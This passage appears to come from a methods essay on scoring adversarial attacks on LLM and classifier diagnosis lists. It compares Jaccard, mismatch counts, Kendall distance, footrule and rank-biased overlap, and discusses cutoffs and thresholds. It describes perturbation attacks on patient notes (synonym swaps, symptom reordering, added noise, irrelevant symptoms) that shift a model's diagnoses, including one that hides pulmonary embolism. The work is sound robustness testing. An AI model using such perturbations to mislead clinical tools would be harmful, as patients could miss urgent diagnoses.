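A model may also refuse to give any diagnosis after the text has changed. If the clean list has five diagnoses and the attacked list has none, the mismatch count is 5 and both overlap and Jaccard similarity are 0, all of which indicate a complete change. The normalized symmetric difference is only 5/10, or half its maximum, because five diagnoses were removed and none were added.

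Even where the scores agree, a refusal gets the same scores as a list of five new diagnoses. A doctor can see that the model has refused and carry on without it, but may not notice that five plausible diagnoses are wrong.

Leaving refusals out of the average is also a poor solution. Suppose an attack on 100 cases causes 10 refusals and an average of 0.5 mismatches in the other 90. The average is 0.5 without the refusals and 0.95 if each refusal counts as five mismatches. Readers can't tell from either average alone how often the model refused, so it makes sense to report the refusal rate and the average for the answered cases separately.

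*Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) compares final diagnoses, not lists, and counts a "flip" if the two diagnoses differ or if the model submits a diagnosis in only one of the two runs. Non-adversarial changes (repeating evidence, paraphrasing it or adding irrelevant text) flipped 8.3% to 31.7% of cases when the models worked without extra support. The flip rate does not separate wrong diagnoses from missing ones.

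If the model refuses both times, both lists are empty and Jaccard similarity is 0/0, which is undefined, so the tester has to choose a value. Scoring two empty lists as identical is reasonable in some settings. For example, in another of Riasat's tasks no gene met the condition, and two models received a Jaccard similarity of 1.00 against the empty correct set. But if a tester scores diagnoses the same way, a model that refuses every case will appear perfectly resistant to attack.

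The score given to two empty sets can noticeably change published averages. Patel measured how similar models' written reasoning was from case to case, using a weighted average of five components. One component, with a weight of 0.10, was the Jaccard similarity of the descriptive terms in each pair of texts. In the condition Patel examined most closely, about half of the pairs had no such terms in either text. Scoring those pairs as 1 instead of 0 raised the overall average from about 0.405 to 0.456. It also split the results into two clusters, around 0.41 and 0.51, with the average between them.

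### Lists that change only their order

Set measures cannot detect reordering. If one top 10 list is the exact reverse of another, their symmetric difference is 0, the same as for two identical lists. Fagin and colleagues object to this because they think a reversed list should score about halfway between an identical list and one with nothing in common.

If an attack reversed the chest-pain list, costochondritis would come first and pulmonary embolism last, but the mismatch count would still be 0 and the Jaccard similarity 1. A doctor who reads all five entries would still see pulmonary embolism, but one who acts on the first two or three might send the patient home with painkillers.

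Pure reordering happens often enough to matter. In Tsintsiper and colleagues' non-adversarial comparison, 2% to 24% of the pairs of lists had the same five diagnoses in a different order, depending on the model and its temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are. The highest figure came from Gemini 2.0 Flash at a temperature of 0.5, where another 18% of pairs were identical in both content and order. A set measure would score both groups, 42% of the pairs, as unchanged, although more than half of them had been reordered.

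A yes-or-no test of robustness can ignore order too. *Relaxing Local Robustness* (2021) defines a classifier as top-k robust at a given input if small changes to that input never alter the set of its k highest-scoring classes. For diagnoses, this means a mismatch count of 0 for every small change. The paper points out that a model can be robust at top 1 without being robust at top 2. For example, an attack might leave pulmonary embolism in first place but replace acute coronary syndrome in second. A model can also be robust at top 5 without being robust at top 1, since the reversed list keeps the same top five but has a different first diagnosis.

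### A small early study of diagnosis lists

Counting the items that drop out of a top k list is an established way to measure an attack's effect. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) made tiny changes to images that left a classifier's label the same but altered the explanation for it, a ranking of the pixels by importance. One of their measures was how many of the original top k pixels dropped out of the top k.

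A small, self-published study applied the same idea to diagnoses. It took notes in which patients describe their symptoms and changed them in four ways:

- Synonym replacement put less common terms in place of the patient's words, such as "pruritus" for itching.
- Symptom reordering changed the sequence in which the symptoms appeared.
- Contextual noise added personal details with no medical relevance, such as the patient's degree and job.
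- Irrelevant symptoms added a symptom of some unrelated disease.

The study calls these changes prompt injection, although none of them adds an instruction to the note. It describes a set of 50 altered notes for each type of change.

It tested two models. Clinical BERT, a language model trained on medical text, worked as a classifier and ranked diseases by score. GPT-3.5 wrote its list as text, and the study matched the names by embedding similarity with a strict threshold of 0.95, which may have counted some rewordings as losses. For each note, the study counted how many diagnoses on the clean list were missing from the attacked list. It did this for several list lengths up to 15, and these are the averages for the top five:

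| Change to the note | Clinical BERT | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym replacement | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| Symptom reordering | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Contextual noise | 0.72 | 2.16 |
| Irrelevant symptoms | 1.48 | 0.74 |

The strongest attack depends on the model. Contextual noise had the largest effect on GPT-3.5, which lost an average of 2.16 of its five diagnoses, equivalent to an overlap of 0.57. On Clinical BERT it had the smallest effect of the four changes, by a narrow margin, and irrelevant symptoms had twice as much effect. The study's conclusion that contextual noise misleads the models best therefore holds only for GPT-3.5. Testing with contextual noise alone would make GPT-3.5 appear three times as easy to manipulate as Clinical BERT, and testing with irrelevant symptoms alone would reverse that ranking. Averaged over all four changes, the two models are almost level, at 0.97 and 1.01 mismatches.

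There are two reasons to be cautious about these numbers. The study reports no control for ordinary variation between runs, so some of the mismatches might have occurred without any attack. Some of the altered notes also differ in medical content. The study's example of reordering adds "severe" to "stomach ache". Adding weight gain to a note about fever, a sore throat and fatigue could reasonably change a doctor's list too.

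A mismatch count is always a whole number, so an average over 50 notes must be a multiple of 0.02. The Clinical BERT averages for reordering (0.95) and synonyms (0.7435 before rounding) are not, so at least some of the results must come from a different number of notes than the 50 described. The synonym average would fit 29 mismatches in 39 notes.

Both models are also long outdated, so the study provides very little evidence about how today's models would respond. It is still useful as a simple example of the method and as a warning against naming any one attack as the strongest.

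### What an average can hide

An attack that causes an average of one mismatch per case in lists of five might replace one diagnosis in every case, or all five in a fifth of the cases and none in the rest.

| | One change in every case | Five changes in a fifth of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Average mismatch count | 1 | 1 |
| Average overlap | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Average Jaccard similarity | 0.67 | 0.80 |
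| Cases with any change | 100% | 20% |

The two attacks have the same average mismatch count and the same average overlap, but they are very different for patients. The first leaves every doctor with a mostly intact list, while the second gives one doctor in five a completely different list and the other four notice nothing wrong.

Average Jaccard similarity does differ, but it misleadingly makes the second attack look milder, because the first lost diagnosis lowers the score more than any later one. So although the measures are interchangeable for a single pair of lists, their averages can rank two attacks differently.

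For the same reason, a reader cannot use the Jaccard formula to convert a published average from one measure to another. Applying the formula to GPT-3.5's average of 2.16 mismatches under contextual noise gives a Jaccard similarity of 0.40, but the true average could be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.57, depending on how the mismatches were spread over the 50 notes.

The average limits how many lists could have changed. An average of 2.16 mismatches per note over 50 notes gives a total of 108 lost diagnoses. No list can lose more than five, so at least 22 lists changed, and possibly all 50 did. For synonym replacement on GPT-3.5, the average of 0.42 gives a total of 21 lost diagnoses. Between 5 and 21 lists changed, so at least 29 of the 50 kept all five original diagnoses.

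Tsintsiper and colleagues report both the share of lists that changed and the average Jaccard similarity, and one can improve while the other worsens. When they raised DeepSeek's temperature from 0.2 to 0.5, the share of pairs with at least one different diagnosis fell from 62% to 58%, but average Jaccard similarity also fell, from 0.75 to 0.74. Pairs with the same five diagnoses score 1, so the average among the changed pairs must have dropped from about 0.60 to 0.55, meaning they had fewer diagnoses in common on average. With only 50 cases, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

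A tester can avoid the ambiguity by publishing how many cases had each number of mismatches, from zero to five. If the lists are of equal length, readers can calculate every average in this section from those six counts.

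## Measures that use order: Kendall distance, footrule and rank-biased overlap

Set measures reflect that the chest-pain attack removed pulmonary embolism from the list, but not that pulmonary embolism had been first or that costochondritis moved from last place to first. A measure has to use the ranks to capture position.

Kendall's tau is a standard way to compare two rankings. It takes every pair of items and checks whether both rankings put them in the same order. If C pairs are in the same order and D pairs are in opposite orders, then

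tau = (C − D) / (C + D)

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for a ranking and its reverse, and 0 when equal numbers of pairs are in the same and opposite order. But the formula requires both rankings to contain the same items. Pulmonary embolism has no rank on the attacked list, so the formula can't count any pair that includes it.

A tester can avoid this by comparing only the diagnoses that appear in both lists. In the clean list, their order is acute coronary syndrome, pneumonia, pericarditis, costochondritis. In the attacked list, costochondritis comes first and the other three follow in their old order. Three pairs keep their order and three reverse, so tau is 0.

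That score reflects only that costochondritis moved. If the adversarial input had replaced pulmonary embolism with panic attack and left the other four diagnoses where they were, the shared diagnoses would be in the same order on both lists. Tau would be 1, a perfect score, even though the most dangerous diagnosis was gone.

Tsintsiper and colleagues used tau-b, a version of Kendall's tau that corrects for ties and equals tau when there are none. At the highest temperature they tested, ChatGPT's lists for male and female patients averaged a Jaccard similarity of only 0.50, but tau-b was 0.74.

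Tau also becomes less useful as an attack replaces more of the list. If the original and altered lists share only two diagnoses, tau can only be 1 or −1, and if they share one or none, it is undefined.

### Kendall distance with a penalty

Fagin and colleagues solve the problem by counting disagreements over every pair of diagnoses that appear on either list. Their method uses the fact that a diagnosis missing from a top-five list must rank below all five on it. So although pulmonary embolism is missing from the attacked list, we can infer that it ranks below the other four original diagnoses.

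Each pair falls into one of four cases:

| Where the two diagnoses appear | Points | Chest-pain example | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on both lists | 1 if their order differs | Costochondritis has moved ahead of three others | 3 |
| Both on one list, only one of them on the other | 1 if the missing one ranked higher on the first list | Pulmonary embolism was ahead of four shared diagnoses; panic attack is ahead of pericarditis | 5 |
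| One on each list | 1 | Pulmonary embolism and panic attack | 1 |
| Both on one list, neither on the other | A penalty from 0 to 1 | None | 0 |

The Kendall distance is the sum of the points, which is 9 here.

The last case needs a penalty because the lists don't show whether the two diagnoses changed order. If an attack removed both pulmonary embolism and acute coronary syndrome, the attacked list wouldn't show which of them the model would now rank higher. A penalty of 0 assumes that their order hasn't changed and gives the smallest distance consistent with the lists. A penalty of 1/2 gives the average distance over all possible orders of the missing diagnoses.

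The distance is largest when the lists have nothing in common. There are then k² pairs with one diagnosis on each list, and k(k − 1) pairs that incur the penalty, so the maximum is

k² + penalty × k(k − 1)

For lists of five, the maximum distance is 25 with a penalty of 0 and 35 with a penalty of 1/2. Dividing the example's distance of 9 by these maximums gives normalized distances of 0.36 and 0.26. The penalty doesn't apply to any pair in this example, but it still changes the normalized score, so a tester who reports a normalized Kendall distance needs to state the penalty.

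Unlike the mismatch count, Kendall distance depends on the rank of the diagnosis that is lost. If nothing else changes, the distance is 9 when panic attack replaces pulmonary embolism in first place, but only 1 when it replaces costochondritis in fifth.

Fagin and colleagues show that Kendall distance also has a mathematical weakness that the mismatch count lacks. When a list changes in two steps, the distance from the first list to the last can be larger than the sum of the distances for the two steps. Suppose a list of pulmonary embolism and acute coronary syndrome changes to pulmonary embolism and panic attack, and then to panic attack and costochondritis. With a penalty of 0, the steps have distances of 1 and 2, but the distance from the first list to the last is 4. A tester who changes a case in stages therefore can't add up the distances for the stages to get an upper limit on the total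 distance.

### Footrule distance

Spearman's footrule adds up how many places each item has moved. For top k lists, Fagin and colleagues place every missing item at the same position below the list, and in their experiments they use k + 1. In the example, that is position 6:

| Diagnosis | Clean rank | Attacked rank | Places moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulmonary embolism | 1 | 6 (missing) | 5 |
| Acute coronary syndrome | 2 | 2 | 0 |
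| Pneumonia | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Pericarditis | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Costochondritis | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Panic attack | 6 (missing) | 4 | 2 |

The total footrule distance is 12. Two lists of k = 5 diagnoses with nothing in common would score k(k + 1) = 30, so the normalized distance is 0.40. Unlike Kendall distance, the footrule distance between the first and last lists in a series is never more than the sum of the distances between consecutive lists.

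The two diagnoses that appear on only one list account for 7 of the 12 points. *An information measure for comparing top k lists* (2013) criticizes both distances for depending so heavily on items that the lists don't share. This is a problem for search engines, whose results often differ so much that the order of the shared ones hardly affects the score. It is less of a problem for diagnoses, because losing one usually matters more than moving it a place or two. The footrule formula quoted in the paper does count how far shared items move, although the paper also objects that the footrule ignores this. Under that formula, costochondritis adds 4 points for moving four places.

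Unlike set measures, the footrule and Kendall distance change when a list is only reordered. Reversing the five-item chest-pain list gives a footrule of 12 and a Kendall distance of 10. The normalized scores are 0.40 for the footrule, 0.40 for the Kendall distance with a penalty of 0, and 0.29 for the Kendall distance with a penalty of 1/2. For longer reversed lists, the first two scores approach 0.5 and the third approaches 0.33. Fagin and colleagues prefer the first two measures because they want a reversed list to score about 0.5, halfway along the scale.

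The reversed list and the attacked list both have a footrule distance of 12, although only the attack removes a diagnosis, pulmonary embolism. The footrule alone therefore can't show whether a diagnosis has disappeared.

### Why equivalent measures can still disagree

Fagin and colleagues prove that the footrule and all their versions of Kendall distance are equivalent, meaning that each measure is always between two fixed multiples of any other, whatever the length of the lists. For example, the Kendall distance with a penalty of 0 is always between half and twice the footrule. Raising the penalty from 0 to 1/2 increases the distance, before normalizing, by at most 50%.

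They conclude that it matters little which measure in the class is used, and they call their own choice arbitrary when they compare search engines. This is reasonable for their mathematical purposes. For example, a method that finds a good compromise between several rankings under one measure will also find a fairly good one under the others.

For a tester reporting attack results, the multiples matter more. Equivalent measures can disagree about which of two attacks did more damage:

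| | Panic attack replaces pulmonary embolism | The same five diagnoses in a new order |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked list | Panic attack, acute coronary syndrome, pneumonia, pericarditis, costochondritis | Pericarditis, costochondritis, pneumonia, pulmonary embolism, acute coronary syndrome |
| Kendall distance, penalty 0 | 9 | 8 |
| Footrule | 10 | 12 |

The replacement changes the list more than the reordering does by Kendall distance, but less by footrule. A tester who picks the measure after seeing the results could choose the one that supports the conclusion they prefer.

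### Average overlap

Another approach applies a set measure repeatedly, comparing the top one, then the top two, and so on down to the top k. The agreement at each depth is the number of diagnoses that both lists include down to that depth, divided by the depth.

| Depth | Added from clean list | Added from attacked list | Shared so far | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pulmonary embolism | Costochondritis | 0 | 0 |
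| 2 | Acute coronary syndrome | Acute coronary syndrome | 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | Pneumonia | Pneumonia | 2 | 0.67 |
| 4 | Pericarditis | Panic attack | 2 | 0.50 |
| 5 | Costochondritis | Pericarditis | 4 | 0.80 |

At depth 5, the number of shared diagnoses rises by two. The attacked list adds pericarditis, which was already in the clean list's top four, and the clean list adds costochondritis, which was already on the attacked list.

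Average overlap is the mean of the five agreements, 0.49. Fagin and colleagues call the corresponding distance, 1 minus average overlap, the intersection metric. Here it is 0.51.

The top ranks have more influence because they also count at every later depth. Replacing pulmonary embolism with panic attack lowers all five agreements and gives an average overlap of 0.54. Replacing costochondritis lowers only the last agreement and gives 0.96. The plain overlap of the two top-five lists is 0.80 in both cases.

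The intersection metric is not in the class of equivalent measures. Fagin and colleagues prove this with a change like one an attack might cause, in which the first item moves to the end of the list and the others move up one place. For this change, the intersection metric is about 1.6 times the normalized footrule in lists of five and 2.3 times in lists of 50, and the ratio keeps growing with the length of the list. The intersection metric therefore puts only modestly more emphasis on the top rank for a typical list of diagnoses, but the difference is larger for a classifier that ranks hundreds of diseases.

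Average overlap can also fall when the next diagnosis added to both lists is the same. Suppose two lists have the same first and third diagnoses but different second ones. Their agreements at depths 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 0.50 and 0.67, so average overlap falls from 0.75 for the top two to 0.72 for the top three.

### Rank-biased overlap

Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, introduced rank-biased overlap (RBO) partly to avoid this problem. RBO uses the same agreements but gives each depth less weight than the one before. If A_d is the agreement at depth d and p is the persistence, then

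RBO = (1 − p) × (A_1 + p × A_2 + p² × A_3 + …)

The weights come from a simple model of a reader who looks at the first item, then continues to each next item with probability p, the persistence, or stops. RBO is the average agreement at the point where the reader stops. A lower p puts more weight on the top ranks, so the best value depends on how far down the list doctors are likely to read.

The sum continues forever, because Webber and colleagues designed RBO for rankings with no fixed end, such as search results. A list of diagnoses has only k items, and the simplest calculation stops there. This is the truncated score, and with a persistence of 0.9 it works out as follows:

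| Depth | Weight | Agreement | Weight × agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.090 | 0.50 | 0.045 |
| 3 | 0.081 | 0.67 | 0.054 |
| 4 | 0.073 | 0.50 | 0.036 |
| 5 | 0.066 | 0.80 | 0.052 |
| Total | 0.410 | | 0.188 |

Two identical lists of five have a truncated RBO of 0.41, because the five weights add up to only 0.41. A score of 0.19 therefore indicates less change than it would if the scale ran all the way from 0 to 1. At this persistence, the imagined reader looks at ten items on average and has a 59% chance of going past the fifth, so 59% of the weight falls on ranks beyond the end of the list.

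A tester who makes this mistake and counts an attack as successful whenever RBO falls below 0.5 will record a success for every attack on a list of five, including attacks that leave the list unchanged.

### Correcting the truncated score

Betello, Siciliano and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Robustness of Sequential Recommender Systems Against Training Data Perturbations*, met this problem in a non-adversarial study of software that recommends films and places. Their solution is to divide the truncated score by the highest value it can reach:

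Rescaled RBO = truncated RBO / (1 − p^k)

They call this Finite RBO. Identical lists now score 1, and the chest-pain example scores 0.188 / 0.410 = 0.46. Kriebel (2024), in *On Rank-Biased Overlap with Finite and Conjoint Domains*, rescales the weights in the same way for rankings drawn from a limited set of items.

The lowest possible score can also need a correction. If a classifier chooses among 24 diseases and the tester compares two of its top-15 lists, the lists must share at least six diseases, so the score can never reach 0. Betello and colleagues give a version that also adjusts for this minimum. Top-five lists from the same classifier don't need this adjustment, because they can have no diseases in common.

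Webber and colleagues' own solution is to estimate the missing part of the sum. The extrapolated score assumes that agreement stays at its last known value forever. For two lists of k items without ties, this adds one term:

Extrapolated RBO = truncated RBO + A_k × p^k

In the example it is 0.188 + 0.80 × 0.590 = 0.66. Identical lists score 1 here too, but 0.47 of the 0.66 comes from ranks that the model never wrote.

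We can also calculate how low or high the full score could be. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *How do Ties Affect the Uncertainty in Rank-Biased Overlap?*, give formulas for both limits. The lower one assumes that the lists share nothing more below the cutoff, and the upper one assumes that they match as much as possible. These are the results at a persistence of 0.9:

| Version of RBO | Chest-pain lists | Two identical lists of five |
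|---|---|---|
| Truncated | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| Rescaled | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| Extrapolated | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Lower limit | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Upper limit | 0.78 | 1.00 |

A paper might call any of the five versions simply "RBO", and knowing which software was used doesn't always identify the version. *A Flexible Resource for Top-Weighted Comparisons Between Sets and Rankings* (Moffat, Mackenzie and colleagues, 2025) provides a package that returns both the lower and upper limits, so for the chest-pain lists it would give 0.40 and 0.78.

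The rescaled version fits best when the tester asked for exactly five diagnoses, because such a list has no sixth place to estimate. The extrapolated version makes more sense when the five are the top of a longer ranking, as with a classifier that scores every disease. But in that case the tester can usually obtain the rest of the ranking, and comparing more of it is better than extrapolating.

The package also includes a newer measure, rank-biased alignment, which weights each shared diagnosis by its ranks in both lists and adds up the weights. For the chest-pain lists at the same persistence, its limits are 0.32 and just above 0.99. We can learn almost nothing about the attack from a range that wide, so this measure is better suited to longer rankings.

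### Ties

So far every diagnosis has had its own rank, as it normally does when a model writes a numbered list. Diagnoses can tie when a classifier gives them the same rounded probability, or when a tester combines several runs by median rank, as Tsintsiper and colleagues did.

Breaking ties alphabetically puts tied diagnoses in the same order on both lists, which makes the lists look more alike than they are. Breaking them at random adds noise. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, describe three ways to include ties in RBO instead.

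Suppose pulmonary embolism and acute coronary syndrome are tied for first place on the clean list, and acute coronary syndrome alone is first on the attacked list. Webber and colleagues' original method places both tied diagnoses first. The agreement at depth 1 is then twice the number of shared first-place diagnoses divided by the sum of the number on each list, or (2 × 1)/(2 + 1) = 2/3.

Corsi and Urbano's first alternative averages over all possible orders of the tied diagnoses. Acute coronary syndrome comes first in half of them, so the agreement is 1/2. They recommend this version when one list is a reference for judging the other, but it gives a list with ties a score below 1 when compared with itself. Their second alternative corrects for the information lost through ties and is intended for comparisons with no reference list. It seems better for an attack test, because the clean list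 is only a baseline and may be wrong.

Ties can have a large effect on RBO. In an example with two six-item rankings and a persistence of 0.8, Corsi and Urbano found that the truncated RBO ranged from 0.34 to 0.71, depending on the order of the tied items.

### Comparing the lists rank by rank

Tsintsiper and colleagues also used two simpler scores. Item-level agreement is the share of ranks that have the same diagnosis on both lists. In the chest-pain example, only the second and third ranks match, so it is 2/5, or 0.40. Depth before first divergence, which they call the cumulative match characteristic, is the number of ranks that match before the first difference, divided by k. The chest-pain lists differ at the first rank, so this score is 0.

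Both are easy to explain to a doctor, but a small shift in the list can change them a lot. If an adversarial input puts panic attack at the top and pushes every other diagnosis down one place, no rank matches and item-level agreement is 0, even though four of the five original diagnoses are still in the same order.

This kind of shift is also difficult for some of the more elaborate measures. The table compares it with the earlier attack in which panic attack replaced pulmonary embolism and nothing else changed:

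| | Panic attack replaces pulmonary embolism | Panic attack pushes the list down |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis lost | Pulmonary embolism | Costochondritis |
| Footrule | 10 | 10 |
| Average overlap | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Rescaled RBO, persistence 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Tau-b on shared diagnoses | 1 | 1 |
| Kendall distance, penalty 0 | 9 | 5 |
| Item-level agreement | 0.80 | 0 |

The first attack hides an emergency, while the second removes only a harmless condition. Yet the footrule, average overlap, RBO and tau-b are the same for both. At every depth, each attacked list is missing exactly one of the clean list's diagnoses, so RBO is the same for both at any persistence. Item-level agreement makes the less harmful attack look far worse. Kendall distance rates the loss of pulmonary embolism as the larger change, but only because it was first on the list. None of these measures accounts for how dangerous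 a condition is.

### How much the choice of measure can change the results

*The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates* (Burger, Walter and Le, 2024) tested several of these measures in real attacks, using ranked lists of words rather than diagnoses. A classifier predicted a disease from a patient's description, and a tool called LIME ranked the words in the description by their influence on the prediction. The attack replaced words in the description to change LIME's ranking while keeping the predicted disease the same.

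They counted an attack as successful once the similarity between the old and new rankings fell below a threshold. At a threshold of 50%, with 50 attacks per measure, the success rates were:

| Measure | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| RBO, persistence 0.9 | 8% |
| RBO, persistence 0.5 | 24% |
| Footrule | 92% |
| Jaccard similarity | 98% |
| "Kendall" | 100% |

The same tool could therefore seem either fairly robust or completely unreliable. Part of the gap arises because the attack used each measure to choose its word replacements, so the altered texts differed too. But the measures also give different results for the same pair of rankings. For one description of heartburn in which the attack changed two words, the similarity ranged from 0.10 to 0.90, depending on the measure.

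Burger and colleagues conclude that Kendall's tau is too sensitive for this purpose, since LIME's rankings vary somewhat even without an attack. However, their printed formula counts the ranks at which the two lists have different items, rather than comparing pairs of items. It is the opposite of item-level agreement, and for the chest-pain lists it gives 3 out of 5. Their result is therefore evidence against comparing lists rank by rank, and we can infer little from it about the Kendall distance of Fagin and colleagues.

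Their footrule also differs. It counts only the items on the original list and adds half the list's length for each one that has disappeared. The chest-pain attack would score 7.5 out of a maximum of 12, or 0.63, compared with 0.40 under Fagin and colleagues' formula. The corresponding similarities, 0.37 and 0.60, fall on opposite sides of the 50% threshold. A tester should therefore publish the formula along with the name of the measure.

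These are the order-based scores for the chest-pain lists. For distances, higher means more change, and for similarities, lower means more change.

| Measure | Type | Score | What affects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall distance, penalty 0 | Distance | 9/25 = 0.36 | Pairs in a different order, including pairs with a missing diagnosis |
| Kendall distance, penalty 1/2 | Distance | 9/35 = 0.26 | The same, plus half a point for each pair whose order is unknown |
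| Footrule, missing items at rank 6 | Distance | 12/30 = 0.40 | How many places each diagnosis moves |
| Average overlap | Similarity | 0.49 | Shared diagnoses at each depth, so early changes count more |
| Truncated RBO, persistence 0.9 | Similarity | 0.19 | The same, with less weight at each depth; cannot exceed 0.41 |
| Rescaled RBO, persistence 0.9 | Similarity | 0.46 | The same as truncated RBO, but identical lists score 1 |
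| Extrapolated RBO, persistence 0.9 | Similarity | 0.66 | Agreement in the top five, and an assumption about lower ranks |
| Item-level agreement | Similarity | 0.40 | Ranks with the same diagnosis on both lists |
| Depth before first divergence | Similarity | 0 | Only the ranks above the first difference |
| Tau-b on shared diagnoses | Similarity, from −1 to 1 | 0 | The order of the shared diagnoses, but not which ones are missing |

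## Choosing how many items to compare and what counts as success

A tester has to choose how many diagnoses to compare before any of these measures gives a number. The chest-pain attack gives these mismatch counts at each cutoff:

| Cutoff | Missing from the attacked list | Mismatch count | Share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | Pulmonary embolism | 1 | 100% |
| Top 2 | Pulmonary embolism | 1 | 50% |
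| Top 3 | Pulmonary embolism | 1 | 33% |
| Top 4 | Pulmonary embolism, pericarditis | 2 | 50% |
| Top 5 | Pulmonary embolism | 1 | 20% |

A tester could accurately report that the attack replaced the whole list or only a fifth of it, depending on how many diagnoses they compare. To report an attack success rate, the tester must also choose a success threshold, the amount of change above which an attack counts as successful. Either choice can change which attack looks strongest.

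### Cutoffs in diagnostic studies

The usual cutoffs come from studies of accuracy, which check whether the correct diagnosis is among a model's first 1, 3, 5 or 10 answers. *Accuracy of Large Language Models When Answering Clinical Research Questions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) combined 168 studies in a network meta-analysis, a method that can rank models even if no study compared them directly. Nineteen of the studies reported top 1 accuracy, seven reported top 3 and seven reported top 5. The analysis has no top 10 category. Only one study contributed to all three groups, so the literature has little data on how a model's result changes with the cutoff.

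In the pooled rankings, human experts ranked above ChatGPT-4 at top 1 and top 3 but below it at top 5. The change in cutoff may not explain this reversal, because the data for each cutoff came mostly from different studies. None of the differences at top 3 were statistically significant.

Dinc and colleagues give better evidence because they scored the same lists at three cutoffs. In 50 complex cases, the correct diagnosis was significantly more likely to be in the top 5 than in the top 1, however much of the case the models had seen. Extending the cutoff from 5 to 10 brought no significant gain for any model. They conclude that five diagnoses may be a practical upper limit for clinicians using these tools.

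This is a reasonable argument for showing doctors five diagnoses, but a weaker one for testing only five. A test on 50 cases could easily miss a small gain, and ranks 6 to 10 can matter in an attack even if they rarely contain the correct diagnosis. For example, comparing the top ten can show whether a diagnosis that left the top five has disappeared or only moved down.

### How the count changes with the cutoff

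Moving the cutoff down one rank adds one diagnosis to each list. If neither new diagnosis appears on the other list down to the new cutoff, the mismatch count rises by 1. If each was already on the other list before the move, the count falls by 1, as it does for the chest-pain patient when the cutoff moves from 4 to 5. Otherwise, the count stays the same.

A deeper cutoff can hide a serious change. Suppose the tester asks for ten diagnoses and the attack moves pulmonary embolism, the most urgent one, from first place to seventh. It would count as missing at top 5 but not at top 7, even though a doctor who reads only the first five entries would not see it.

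When a model can name any disease, nothing forces lost diagnoses to return, and an attack can replace the entire list at any cutoff. A classifier that ranks a fixed set of n diseases is different. At k = n both lists contain every disease, so the count must be 0. Since it can fall by at most 1 per rank, it can't be higher than n − k at cutoff k. It can't be higher than k either, because the list has only k diagnoses to lose. The highest possible mismatch count is therefore

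min(k, n − k)

Two lists with no connection to each other will also share some diseases by luck. *An overlapping set of genes*, a study of lung development, gives the standard formula for the expected overlap of two random selections, which is the product of their sizes divided by the size of the pool. For two lists of k diseases, that is k²/n. The other k − k²/n diseases are mismatches, so two unrelated lists differ on average by

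k(n − k) / n

The self-published study of altered patient notes used a dataset called Symptom2Disease, which both Ahmed and *An Advanced NLP Framework for Automated Medical Diagnosis with DeBERTa* (2025) describe as having 24 diseases with 50 descriptions each. With n = 24, the two formulas give:

| | Top 5 | Top 7 | Top 10 | Top 13 | Top 15 | Top 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest possible count | 5 | 7 | 10 | 11 | 9 | 0 |
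| Average for unrelated lists | 3.96 | 4.96 | 5.83 | 5.96 | 5.63 | 0 |

Two random top-five lists share at least one disease 73% of the time. Beyond the top 12, the average count for unrelated lists starts to fall, so comparing longer lists can produce a smaller count even if the attack is just as disruptive.

One way to correct for this is to divide the mismatch count by the average for unrelated lists. A result of 0% then means the same diseases on both lists, and 100% means no more in common than chance would produce. *Stabilizing Sparse Cox Model using Clinical Structures in Electronic Medical Records* (2014) uses an equivalent score, the consistency index, to check whether a model picks the same variables each time researchers retrain it. If r is the number of shared items, the index is

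(r × n − k²) / [k(n − k)]

If m is the number of mismatches, then r = k − m, and the index equals 1 minus the ratio of m to the average expected by chance. With 24 diseases, one mismatch in the top five gives an index of 0.75.

### The symptom study at five cutoffs

The study of altered notes reported its mismatch counts at the top 5, 7, 10, 13 and 15. These are the averages for Clinical BERT, which ranked diseases by score, with each count also given as a percentage of the average for unrelated lists:

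| Change to the note | Top 5 | Top 7 | Top 10 | Top 13 | Top 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym replacement | 0.74 (19%) | 1.05 (21%) | 1.41 (24%) | 1.69 (28%) | 1.82 (32%) |
| Symptom reordering | 0.95 (24%) | 1.50 (30%) | 2.05 (35%) | 2.16 (36%) | 2.06 (37%) |
| Contextual noise | 0.72 (18%) | 0.80 (16%) | 0.82 (14%) | 0.94 (16%) | 1.00 (18%) |
| Irrelevant symptoms | 1.48 (37%) | 1.68 (34%) | 2.05 (35%) | 2.05 (34%) | 1.88 (33%) |

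Which attack a tester finds most effective depends on the cutoff they report. Adding irrelevant symptoms removed the most diagnoses from the top 5, but reordering tied with it at the top 10 and removed the most at the top 13 and top 15.

The count for reordering peaks at top 13 and then falls because the number of diseases is limited. The average for unrelated lists falls by almost the same proportion, so the effect of reordering relative to chance hardly changes, and the drop doesn't show that the lists agree better further down.

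Whether synonym replacement seems to have a weaker or stronger effect on longer lists depends on the comparison used. From the top 5 to the top 15, the share of diagnoses lost falls from 15% to 12%, but the loss relative to chance rises from 19% to 32%.

GPT-3.5 had its largest losses under contextual noise:

| | Top 5 | Top 7 | Top 10 | Top 13 | Top 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average mismatch count | 2.16 | 3.14 | 4.28 | 4.38 | 4.38 |
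| Share of the list | 43% | 45% | 43% | 34% | 29% |

The count doubles between top 5 and top 15, while the share of the list falls by a third. Almost all of that fall happens after top 10, where the count barely rises. Perhaps many of the model's lists stopped at around ten diagnoses, leaving few more to compare at top 15. In that case, dividing by 15 makes the attack look weaker than it was. Another possibility is that new losses and returning diagnoses cancelled out. The study doesn't report how long the lists were, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

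Some diagnoses returned at deeper ranks. Under synonym replacement, GPT-3.5's average count fell from 0.60 at top 7 to 0.56 at top 10, which can only happen if a diagnosis that had seemed lost appears further down.

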